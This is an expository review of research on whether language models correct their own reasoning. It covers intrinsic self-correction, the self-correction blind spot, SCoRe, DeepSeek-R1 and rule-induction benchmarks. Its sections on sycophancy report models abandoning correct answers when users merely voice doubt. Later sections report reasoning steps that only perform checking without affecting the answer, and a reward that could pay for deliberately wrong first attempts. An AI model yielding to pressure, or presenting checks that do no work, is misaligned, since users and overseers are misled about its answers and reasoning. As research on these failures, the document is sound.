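*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without outside information. In its experiments, a model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer, and then answered again with the feedback in its context. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on those problems, but its accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, fell from 75.8 per cent to 38.1 after one round.

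Earlier researchers had reported gains on the same datasets. Huang and colleagues found that the software in those studies had access to the correct answers and stopped the process as soon as the model was right. This rule forces b to zero, so accuracy can't fall. With it, GPT-4 rose to 97.5 per cent on GSM8K, and GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7 per cent on CommonSenseQA. Even random guessing would improve. With five options, a guesser is right 20 per cent of the time, but a second guess among the other four whenever the first is wrong raises that to 40 per cent.

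Some other gains came from a poor first prompt. On a writing task, an earlier study gave the model fuller instructions in the review step than at the start. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the initial score was 81.8, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that a prompt such as "find problems with your answer" suggests that there are problems. In their example, a model was asked where you can find a snake in tall grass. It chose "field", then switched to "tropical forest" when told to look for problems. With a neutral prompt, it kept "field".

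They also recommended a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. If a model assigns a 60 per cent probability to judging its answer correct and 40 per cent to judging it wrong, it will reject the answer in 40 per cent of runs at a temperature of 1 and in none at zero.

With neutral prompts and zero temperature, all four of the paper's main models improved on average over six datasets, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points, and the paper has no error bars. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 went from 75.92 to 76.00 per cent, a net gain of one question in 1,221. One model in a further test, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, improved much more, from 74.5 to 88.6 per cent on GSM8K. But the version with 3 billion parameters scored 85.2 per cent on its first answers, so something other than mathematical ability had probably lowered the larger model's initial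 score.

Despite their titles, the two papers nearly agree on what a neutral review does. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to "verify whether your answer is correct", its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5 to 91.0 per cent, a loss of one question in 200. The wording of the prompt seems to account for many of the large losses. Temperature explains less, since Llama 2 lost 18.5 points on GSM8K in one round at a temperature of zero. Neither team found that review helped most of these models much, and all of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

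*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) addresses the point about wording with a reviewing prompt that tells the model not to assume the answer is right or wrong, and to report an error only if it can identify a specific one.

### The same error from the user and from the model

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to test whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to use it by placing the same error in two positions. In one condition, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues from a wrong answer placed at the start of its own response, as if it had written it. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user politely and at some length, but when the error is in its own response, it stops without correcting it.

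Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

1 − P(correct | error in the model's response) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means the error's position makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from the error in its own response. For Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, the two probabilities on school mathematics were 0.655 and 0.974, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 0.33. The blind spot was larger, at 0.57, on trivial questions like 1 + 1, even though the model can do such sums.

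The benchmark has three parts. The easiest has 286 trivial questions, the next has 1,313 school problems into which another model inserted mistakes, and the hardest has 448 mathematical solutions containing mistakes that language models had made themselves. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6 per cent of the trivial errors in its own response, while Mistral Small recovered from 4.2 per cent. Because the measure is a ratio, it can be large even when a model corrects few errors from either source. On the hardest problems, Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 89 per cent, but it corrected only 18 per cent of the user's errors and 2 per cent of those in its own response.

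When Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's response, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3 per cent, to roughly 7 per cent. On the school problems, the models' average accuracy rose from 18 to 80 per cent, close to the 88 per cent they reached when the error was the user's. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

This shows that the models could solve most of these problems but needed a prompt to continue. Adding "Wait" to every answer might not raise accuracy, because it may also make a model reconsider answers that were right. Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so the experiment measures c but can't estimate b.

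The two conditions differ not only in whose error it is but also in whether the model has to keep writing. A model has to respond to a user's message, which gives it room to calculate, but it can stop immediately if its own response already contains a complete answer. Some of the blind spot may therefore be a habit of stopping too early. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate authorship from position in the conversation, and so uses the term "conversational role".

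### Training data and the conversational-role direction

Tsui looked for the cause in the examples that developers use to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. These mostly show polished answers. In the ordinary datasets Tsui checked, the median example contained no words like "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. In two large collections of text written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

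To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained corrections. The model's blind spot fell by 76.0 per cent, averaged over the three parts of the benchmark. More than 98 per cent of the examples were not about mathematics, so the training probably taught a general habit of correcting errors rather than the answers. The percentage slightly overstates the improvement, because on two of the three parts the model also became worse at correcting the user's errors, which narrows the gap between the two success rates. On the school problems, its success rate rose from 2 to 36 per cent for errors in its own response and fell from 65 to 56 per cent for the user's errors.

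Reasoning models had small blind spots, and a few were slightly better at correcting errors in their own responses than errors from the user. Their training data contain many corrections. Many of these models were also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and may contribute separately to this result.

Tsui then looked for the difference inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each error, Tsui recorded the activations at its last token in both conditions and averaged the difference:

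d = average of (h_model − h_user)

Here h_model is the activation when the error is in the model's response, and h_user is the activation when it is in the user's message. Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of d while the model processes its own error moves the activations towards what they would be if the user had made the error.

In Llama, subtracting three times d raised the share of corrected school problems from 1.9 to 25.8 per cent, while subtracting a random direction of the same length left it at 1.9. Llama corrected 65.2 per cent of the user's errors, so steering closed a little over a third of the gap. Although d came from the school problems, subtracting it also helped Llama on the other two parts of the benchmark. But at five times d, Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions fell from 49 to 27 per cent.

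Unlike a successful probe, this is causal evidence, but d is only part of the explanation. "Wait" produces many more corrections while hardly moving the activations along d, so it must work mainly in some other way.

Tsui's own check on natural errors shows the most important limit on the blind spot. Tsui took mistakes that three models of seven or eight billion weights had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as the user's. The models corrected 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them, depending on the model and dataset. Without the hardest competition problems, the share on one of the datasets was still only 10.5 to 12.5 per cent.

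So small models miss some errors they can correct, but for about nine in ten of their natural errors, changing the speaker didn't help. The models may have lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, or they may have failed for some other reason. The 64.5 per cent figure describes inserted errors, most of which the models could correct when the user made them. It doesn't measure the share of ordinary mistakes that models could fix by rechecking their answers.

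### A spectral theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. As a model writes, it passes through a series of internal states, h₀, h₁ and so on. A small disturbance to an early state may grow or fade as the model goes on. Petrova and Vejsiu describe this with

F_T = J₁J₂…J_T, where J_t = ∂h_t/∂h_{t−1}

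Each J_t describes how a small change in one state changes the next, and F_T combines T such steps. The spectral radius ρ of F_T is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. When F_T is applied repeatedly, any disturbance dies out if ρ is below 1, while some disturbances grow if ρ is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1, because its error then grows until it dominates what the model writes next.

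Their measurements fit this pattern. Two models without reasoning training had ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots above 60 per cent, while two reasoning models had ρ values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots below 10 per cent. But any other difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones, such as training data full of corrections, would fit those four results equally well. The theory also can't easily explain why one model's blind spot varies so much between tasks. In Tsui's results, Qwen 2.5 7B had a blind spot of 18 per cent on trivial questions and 79 per cent on school mathematics, but Petrova and Vejsiu assign it a single ρ of 1.22.

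The bigger problem is "Wait". According to the theory, a correcting word works if and only if

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

where κ measures the disturbance that the word causes, relative to the size of the model's state. Petrova and Vejsiu put κ for "Wait" at about 0.243 and compare it with the threshold for ρ = 0.95, which is 0.026. But none of their language models has a ρ of 0.95. The ordinary ones are all above 1, where Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold "vacuous" and say that reinforcement learning must first bring ρ down. Those are precisely the kind of models that "Wait" helped in Tsui's experiments, without any further training.

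The proof is also inconsistent, because its calculation requires κ to be smaller than the threshold but its conclusion requires κ to be larger. It treats the model's own error as a disturbance to the model's internal state and the user's error as ordinary text. In Tsui's benchmark both errors enter as text, so the theory doesn't describe the experiment it is meant to explain. The paper also gives an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent for its four language models before any correction, but their individual values average 35.7 per cent, and 64.5 is Tsui's average for 14 other models.

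Tsui's training-data explanation currently has much better support, partly from an intervention in which changing the data changed the behaviour.

### Giving up right answers

The models Tsui tested often failed to reconsider wrong answers. Many models also make the opposite mistake and abandon right answers when a user only expresses doubt. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues measured this in *Are You Sure?* (2023) with their FlipFlop experiment. A model first answered a classification question. A simulated user then questioned the answer without giving a reason, and the model kept or changed it. They ran 67,640 of these conversations across ten models, seven tasks and five ways of expressing doubt.

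When challenged, the models changed 46 per cent of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. "Are you sure?" alone lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. The changes were not random, since every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Accuracy still fell because many more of the initial answers were right than wrong.

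GPT-4's results show how this follows from the formula. It initially answered 88.4 per cent of questions correctly, then changed 10.4 per cent of its right answers and 30.3 per cent of its wrong ones. Even if every change to a wrong answer had corrected it, accuracy would have fallen to about 82.7 per cent, a drop of about 5.7 points. Laban and colleagues measured a slightly larger drop of 6.4 points, as one would expect if GPT-4 replaced some wrong answers with other wrong answers.

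Small models still behave like this in 2026. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model with simple doubt, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and social pressure. The models changed 41.8 and 43.1 per cent of their correct answers to wrong ones, and corrected only 12.5 and 14.0 per cent of their wrong answers. At these rates, pushback would raise accuracy only for a model that started below about 25 per cent. The paper found no direction in the activations that could control this behaviour, in contrast to Tsui's results on conversational role.

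In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) removed the social pressure and showed models a written argument for a wrong option after they had chosen the right one. The seven models tested gave up their right answers in 17.5 to 97.3 per cent of cases. GPT-5.1, with its reasoning mode switched off, did so in 23.4 per cent. Adding a note that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate for every model, by 7.1 percentage points on average. Models may therefore give extra weight to text attributed to them even when it arrives in the user's message, which the blind spot experiments alone could not show. Because every first answer was right, the test measures only the harm from bad arguments, not any benefit from good ones.

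*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) is the most careful repeat on current models. It covers eleven closed models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in about 760,000 replayed conversations. Huang and Zhang reran each conversation without the user's objection and subtracted the answer changes that still occurred from the total. On the harder arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26 per cent of its answers without any objection, changes that a plain flip rate would count as yielding to pressure.

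Most of the study used 240 short moral cases, where changing the verdict isn't necessarily an error. The effect of pushback depended strongly on its form. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently than when the user didn't object, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13.1 points for the stated opinion and 21.7 for the mild dispute. Across ten of the models, the ranking by how much stated opinions moved them had almost no correlation with the ranking for mild disputes. Neither of these two objections moved Claude Opus 5, even on cases where its own answers varied between attempts.

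That last result makes it hard to maintain that current models generally give way when challenged. But holding firm on a moral question does not show that a model can judge its own errors well. Huang and Zhang tested this with arithmetic problems that had known answers. Under pressure, one model recalculated and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without writing out any new calculation. When the researchers inserted a written derivation into the model's earlier answer, it could lead the model to keep a wrong result as well as a right one.

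## Does training for long reasoning produce real self-correction?

Training for long reasoning has made models much better at correcting their own mistakes while they are still working towards an answer. But once they have stated an answer, most of the checking they write only confirms it.

Several groups have trained models to imitate many examples of corrected mistakes, but this works poorly on the mistakes a model makes itself. Tsui's finding that reasoning models have small blind spots and are trained on many corrections suggests this simple approach.

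### Why imitating corrections is not enough

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 mathematics problems. The model answered each one, read an instruction beginning "There might be an error in the solution above", and answered again. Its accuracy fell from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent, because it corrected a wrong answer on 4.6 per cent of the problems but replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 15.8 per cent.

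They then collected transcripts in which the second attempt corrected the first, and trained the model to imitate them. The trained model's accuracy fell from 55.4 per cent on the first attempt to 41.2 per cent on the second. Every transcript showed a wrong answer being corrected, so the model had no examples of keeping a right one. After such examples were added, the model mostly stopped changing right answers to wrong ones, but it corrected its answers to only 2.6 per cent of the problems. A variant trained on wrong answers paired with right ones, with the same kind of examples added, changed no answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

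Kumar and colleagues give two reasons why training a model to imitate transcripts of corrections doesn't reliably teach it to correct itself. First, the transcripts contain mistakes the model made before training, and the trained model makes different ones. In their tests, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, the model can learn to write the best first answer it can and then copy it, which they call behaviour collapse.

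Choosing the errors more carefully doesn't seem to help. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) built a set of errors meant to cover the plausible mistakes, but training on them still didn't produce self-correction. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training problems with a real correction in their transcripts, from 0 to 100 per cent. The chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one stayed between 5 and 6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and around 4 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. Tsui's training did shrink the blind spot, but the benchmark for it measures recovery from inserted errors rather than the model's own.

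### SCoRe: two attempts and a bonus

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore practises on its own current mistakes. But it can still learn to stop revising, because a second answer that repeats a correct first answer gets the same score as one that fixes a mistake. When Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, both attempts improved, but the second did not improve more than the first, and the model soon stopped changing its answers.

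Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward r₂ for a correct second attempt and pays a penalty if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model:

maximise the average of r₂ − β × KL(new first attempts, original first attempts)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the size of the penalty. Because the first attempt can hardly change, the model can increase its reward only by improving on that attempt in the second.

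The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), with α ideally above 1

With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a reward of 3, two right answers earn 2, two wrong answers earn 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns −1. A model could therefore earn more by deliberately getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. There is no sign that this happened, since first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0 per cent.

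After SCoRe training, accuracy on the second attempt reached 64.4 per cent. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, because the second attempt had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 afterwards. But 14.4 of those 15.6 points come from spoiling fewer right answers, and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The trained model changed 2.3 per cent of its right first answers to wrong ones, down from 30 per cent, and fixed 14.5 per cent of its wrong first answers, up from about 10 per cent. So in mathematics SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone, and some of the original loss probably came from an instruction that hinted at an error.

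The evidence of repair was stronger in programming. On HumanEval, a set of coding problems, the trained model's accuracy rose from 52.4 to 64.6 per cent between attempts. It fixed 15.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 7.9 per cent before training. In mathematics, leaving out the first stage of training cut the 4.4-point gain to 2.2 points, and leaving out the bonus in the second stage cut it to 2.6.

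### How DeepSeek-R1 came to write "wait"

SCoRe pays for correction directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that started to recheck its work without any such payment. The cleanest case is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without example solutions. (The released R1 also learned from thousands of examples of conversational reasoning.)

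R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each question. A program rewarded a correct final answer and the required format, and ignored everything else in the reasoning. It then compared each response's reward r with the rest of its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If all 16 responses have the right format and 4 have the right answer, A is about 1.73 for each of those 4 and −0.58 for each of the other 12. Training makes the tokens in the correct responses more likely, including any "wait".

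During training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its responses grew much longer. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. In DeepSeek's example, the model is solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x and has reached a fourth-degree equation by squaring when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the first step.

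This reward is the same whether a chain of reasoning goes wrong and recovers or never goes wrong, and rechecking a right answer five times doesn't reduce it. So "wait" may have become more common because rechecking helps, or because it happened to accompany other habits that help. The rise in accuracy is consistent with both explanations.

### A prover that grades its own proofs

Rewarding the final answer does not work for proofs, which may have no numerical answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier first. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had fatal ones. The verifier listed a proof's faults and gave it a score s′. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score.

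A verifier could still earn the full reward if it gave a bad proof the right score but made up the faults. Shao and colleagues trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The prover had a weakness much like Tsui's blind spot. When it wrote a proof and graded it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward in training was

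R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-grade × quality of self-criticism)

provided that the format was right. Suppose the verifier gives a proof 0. A prover that claims a perfect score earns nothing, while one that admits the failure and describes the fault properly earns 0.24. A correct proof with a correct self-grade earns 1. Unlike R1's reward, this one pays the model for registering a conflict even when it can't yet repair it.

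After training, the prover could write a proof, grade it, reread both and try again, and its proofs improved with more attempts. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues had it keep a pool of 64 proofs, with 64 analyses of each, and revise them for up to 16 rounds. Human experts judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. Since the search also made many parallel attempts, these scores don't isolate the effect of correction. Better evidence is that on problems the prover didn't fully solve, it usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

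Other systems generate, verify and revise answers in separate steps. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes one of them, a Google agent called Aletheia, which solved six of ten research problems whose solutions were not yet public.

### What happens after the first answer

Kang and colleagues tested whether visible checking has any effect in eight open reasoning models, including a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, on five sets of mathematics problems. They collected 3,427 reasoning chains from each model and used another language model to find every possible answer in each chain. They counted the text after the first such answer as reflection.

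Over 90 per cent of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used between 16.8 and 47.8 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Those figures make reflection look nearly useless, but a check on a right answer ought to confirm it, and many of the first answers were right. It is fairer to ask how many wrong first answers the models repaired. One of Kang and colleagues' own experiments gives an estimate. Qwen3-8B averaged 84.7 per cent when it ran to the end and 80.9 per cent when software stopped it at its first answer. The extra text therefore repaired about a fifth of the errors, after subtracting any right answers it spoiled. On the easiest of the five sets, accuracy rose from 94.4 to 97.4 per cent, so more than half of the errors disappeared. (The software may sometimes have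 stopped the model too early, which would make both estimates too high.)

Reinforcement learning seems to have done little to improve this kind of self-correction. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The smaller model gained 7.7 points from more accurate first answers and 0.1 from reflection, and the larger one gained 4.6 and 0.3.

### Changes of course

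A model can also abandon its approach halfway, whether or not it has stated an answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) looked for such shifts in more than a million reasoning chains, mostly from small Qwen and Llama models that they trained with R1's method. GPT-4o judged whether each chain contained a shift. Shifts occurred in about 6 per cent of the chains and were usually associated with failure. In mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right in 28.2 per cent of the chains with a shift and 66.1 per cent of those without.

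Some of that gap arises because models shift more often on hard problems. For the smallest Qwen model, the gap in mathematics was 18 points overall but about 8 when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared chains on the same problem. Even the smaller gap doesn't show that shifts do harm, because a model may change course when its attempt is already failing.

Their result for DeepSeek-R1 deserves little weight. In their set-up, R1 solved only 54.3 per cent of the problems when it didn't change course. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, measured 91.9 per cent on the same 500 problems, so the prompts or the scoring in the first set-up probably lowered R1's score.

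d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also forced the smallest model to reconsider by asking again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" added. Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. From their counts, it fixed 23.3 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled 22.8 per cent of its right ones. By the accuracy formula from the previous section, those rates help only a model that starts below about 50 per cent, as this one did.

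### Errors inserted into the chain

Silver and colleagues tested recovery from errors more directly. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model inserted an error, and the first model continued as if it had written all of the text. In one problem, a worker's overtime rate is 1.2 times her normal pay, and the inserted error changed it to 1.5. Llama 3.3 calculated with 1.5, then corrected the rate to the 1.2 given in the problem and recalculated.

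The table gives the percentage of problems solved without and with an inserted error.

| Model | Trained for reasoning | School problems, no error | School problems, error | Competition problems, no error | Competition problems, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | yes | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
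| Qwen 2.5 72B | no | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | no | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Command R7B | no | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |

R1 recovered almost completely, but it is by far the largest model here, so QwQ and Gemma, which are similar in size, make a better comparison. On the school problems, QwQ still solved 66.4 per cent and Gemma 12.1 per cent. Yet the two large models without reasoning training also recovered in many cases. Silver and colleagues infer that reasoning training amplifies an ability that strong models already have.

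A model's ability to correct itself can depend on the style of the reasoning it is continuing. When another model wrote the opening of the solution, QwQ's score on the school problems dropped from 66.4 to 24.0 per cent, apparently because the unfamiliar style didn't trigger its usual self-questioning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) also found that a change of style alone can impair recovery.

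Inserted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. The wrong overtime rate contradicts a number in the question, but a badly chosen method may not contradict anything in the context. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four older open models mostly failed to notice their errors while reasoning. They responded when an outside program inserted an expression of doubt, but they solved fewer than 40 per cent of the problems even when told where the error was.

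### Early correction or late confirmation?

These results support two readings of what reasoning models have learned. One is that they do correct themselves, but mostly before they state a first answer, so Kang and colleagues' count leaves out most of their corrections. If so, models should recover from errors inserted partway through their reasoning, and the steps after a check should be more accurate than the steps it examined. The other reading is that most reflection only confirms an answer the model already has. If so, the model should have settled on its answer before it starts checking, and altering the checks should not change that answer.

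R1's recovery from inserted errors is consistent with early correction. So are the results of *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which traced what happened when a model checked a single step and explicitly corrected it. Correction raised the share of correct steps from 64 to 84 per cent, and the model used 20 per cent of the corrected steps to derive the correct final answer, compared with 5 per cent of the original steps. *Thought Anchors* (2025) replaced single sentences with ones of a different meaning and let the model finish the chain 100 times. The sentences that most influenced the result were typically those in which the model planned or backtracked. Better first answers after reinforcement learning are weaker evidence of self-correction, because a model could also produce them by making fewer mistakes.

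The best evidence for confirmation comes from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, whose updated version covers open models from 2026. They slightly changed the numbers in one step of a chain and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, then averaged the sizes of the two effects. The second measurement matters because a step can look useless in the first if earlier steps already contain its result. On competition mathematics, about 35 per cent of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's had an average effect of at most 0.005, out of a maximum of 1. Most of these were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 314 chains with steps it had flagged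 as empty, and the model's preferred answer never changed during those steps. Because it examined only chains with flagged steps, the result doesn't show how common such steps are.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found both patterns in the same models. They trained probes to predict, from the activations partway through a chain of thought, which of four options DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS 120B would choose. On questions that mostly need recall, the probes could often predict the final choice near the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, R1's choice became predictable from the activations and from the text at about the same rate, so R1 was apparently still working out its answer as it reasoned. The difference between the two kinds of question was less sharp for GPT-OSS.

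Backtracking appeared almost only in chains where the probe also showed a large shift between options, although the two didn't consistently occur at the same step. This is evidence against treating "wait" as mere filler. It also helps explain Kang and colleagues' figures, because their models reflected more on easy problems, where there is less to correct, than on hard ones.

The visible text can understate correction as well as overstate it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often gave the right final answer even though their written reasoning still contained an inserted error. Counting written corrections would miss those cases.

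The question is harder to settle for the strongest closed models of 2026. Most of these experiments require the full chain of reasoning, access to the activations, or a way to insert text into the model's own response. Silver and colleagues note that many closed models don't let users insert text this way. Kimi-K2.6, an open model, is among the newest models in any of these audits.

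## Can models propose hypotheses that make checkable predictions?

Language models have been good at proposing rules since GPT-4 in 2023, at least when a program could check the rules against examples. Predicting the results of real experiments is much harder for them. In a benchmark from April 2026, the best model was right about a quarter of the time, and human experts about a fifth. Unlike the models, though, the experts could tell which of their predictions were likely to be right.

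### Turning rules into programs

In the usual procedure, researchers show a model some examples, and the model writes several candidate rules in words, then turns each rule into a short program. Software runs the programs on the examples, keeps those that fit, and sends the others back to the model to fix.

Suppose the examples are lists of numbers, each with one number as the output:

- [2, 7, 5] → 2
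- [3, 9, 4] → 3
- [6, 1, 8] → 6

"Return the smallest number" and "return the first number" both fit the first two pairs. On the third, a program that returns the smallest number gives 1 instead of 6, so the software rejects it. The model might repair the rule as "return the smallest number, unless the list contains an 8, in which case return the first". The repaired rule fits all three pairs. It still makes new predictions, even though it looks like the ad hoc changes that Popper rejected. For the list [5, 3, 9], it predicts 3 and "return the first number" predicts 5, so the correct output for that list would rule out at least one of them.

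A program gives a definite output for each input, so nobody can reinterpret its prediction after seeing the result. The check also comes from outside the model, unlike in intrinsic self-correction.

*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's ability to propose rules for 100 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden transformation, and the solver has to transform a new grid in the same way. GPT-4 solved 17 puzzles when it answered directly. It solved 30 when it wrote 64 candidate rules per puzzle, condensed them to 8, and wrote 8 programs for each remaining rule, with up to three rounds of repair.

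Human annotators found a correct rule among the 64 candidates for 49 of the puzzles, and GPT-4 turned 33 of those rules into correct programs. So GPT-4 failed more often at finding a correct rule than at programming one. Programs that fitted all the examples in an ARC puzzle almost always worked on the new grid too, but this may not hold for tasks where many different rules fit the same few examples.

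### Stating a rule and applying it

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used a similar loop on four sets of tasks in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, which is also the source of the choice between the smallest and the first number. In the MiniSCAN set, GPT-4 saw 14 commands in invented words with their translations and had to work out the grammar. When it translated new commands directly, it got 62 per cent right but never solved a task without a mistake. When it wrote grammar rules and a parser applied them, it solved up to 95 per cent of the tasks.

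When GPT-4 had to apply its own rules instead of leaving that to the parser, the share of MiniSCAN tasks it solved fell from over 80 per cent to almost zero. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with ARC. Even with a rule written by a person, GPT-4 solved only 19 of the 100 puzzles when it had to apply the rule itself, compared with 45 when it could write a program.

GPT-4 also rarely replaced a failed rule with a new one. Qiu and colleagues found that it mostly added exceptions to its first rule. In one task it began with "Remove the value 2 from the input list" and changed this to removing 6 if the list contained one, and otherwise 2. Adding exceptions can't correct a first guess that is entirely wrong.

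Later reasoning models seem much better at applying the rules they state. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 puzzles like ARC's but simpler. In over 90 per cent of the cases they examined, the model's grid followed its stated rule. This is an easier test than Qiu and colleagues' because the model wrote the rule and the grid in the same answer, after reasoning about both.

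The rules were often odd. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row, but Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them by their colour codes and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right output, but the codes were arbitrary numbers, so renumbering the colours could have broken it. With medium reasoning effort and no outside tools, o3 produced the right grid for 77.1 per cent of the puzzles when they were given as text, but for only 5.6 per cent when they were given as images. Many of the rules that models wrote for the images still captured the intended idea.

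Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that models now find it at least as hard to discover a rule as to apply one. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) puts models in a text adventure where a hidden rule determines which weapon defeats which guardian. For instance, the guardian's class might determine the weapon's size, and the guardian's role might determine the weapon's colour. Accounts of earlier journeys always contain enough information to work out the rule. The six models tested included GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, and people beat the strongest by 13 per cent on acting efficiently and by 30 per cent on stating the rule. However, having to carry out several steps in order still held the models back, and the human group had only seven members. In *CL-bench* (2026), models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 6 per cent fewer tasks when they had to discover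 a pattern in data or a simulation than when the prompt supplied the rules.

Models may still be less accurate on long inputs. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B an explicit procedure for deciding whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive, but the model's accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so this result may not hold for newer models.

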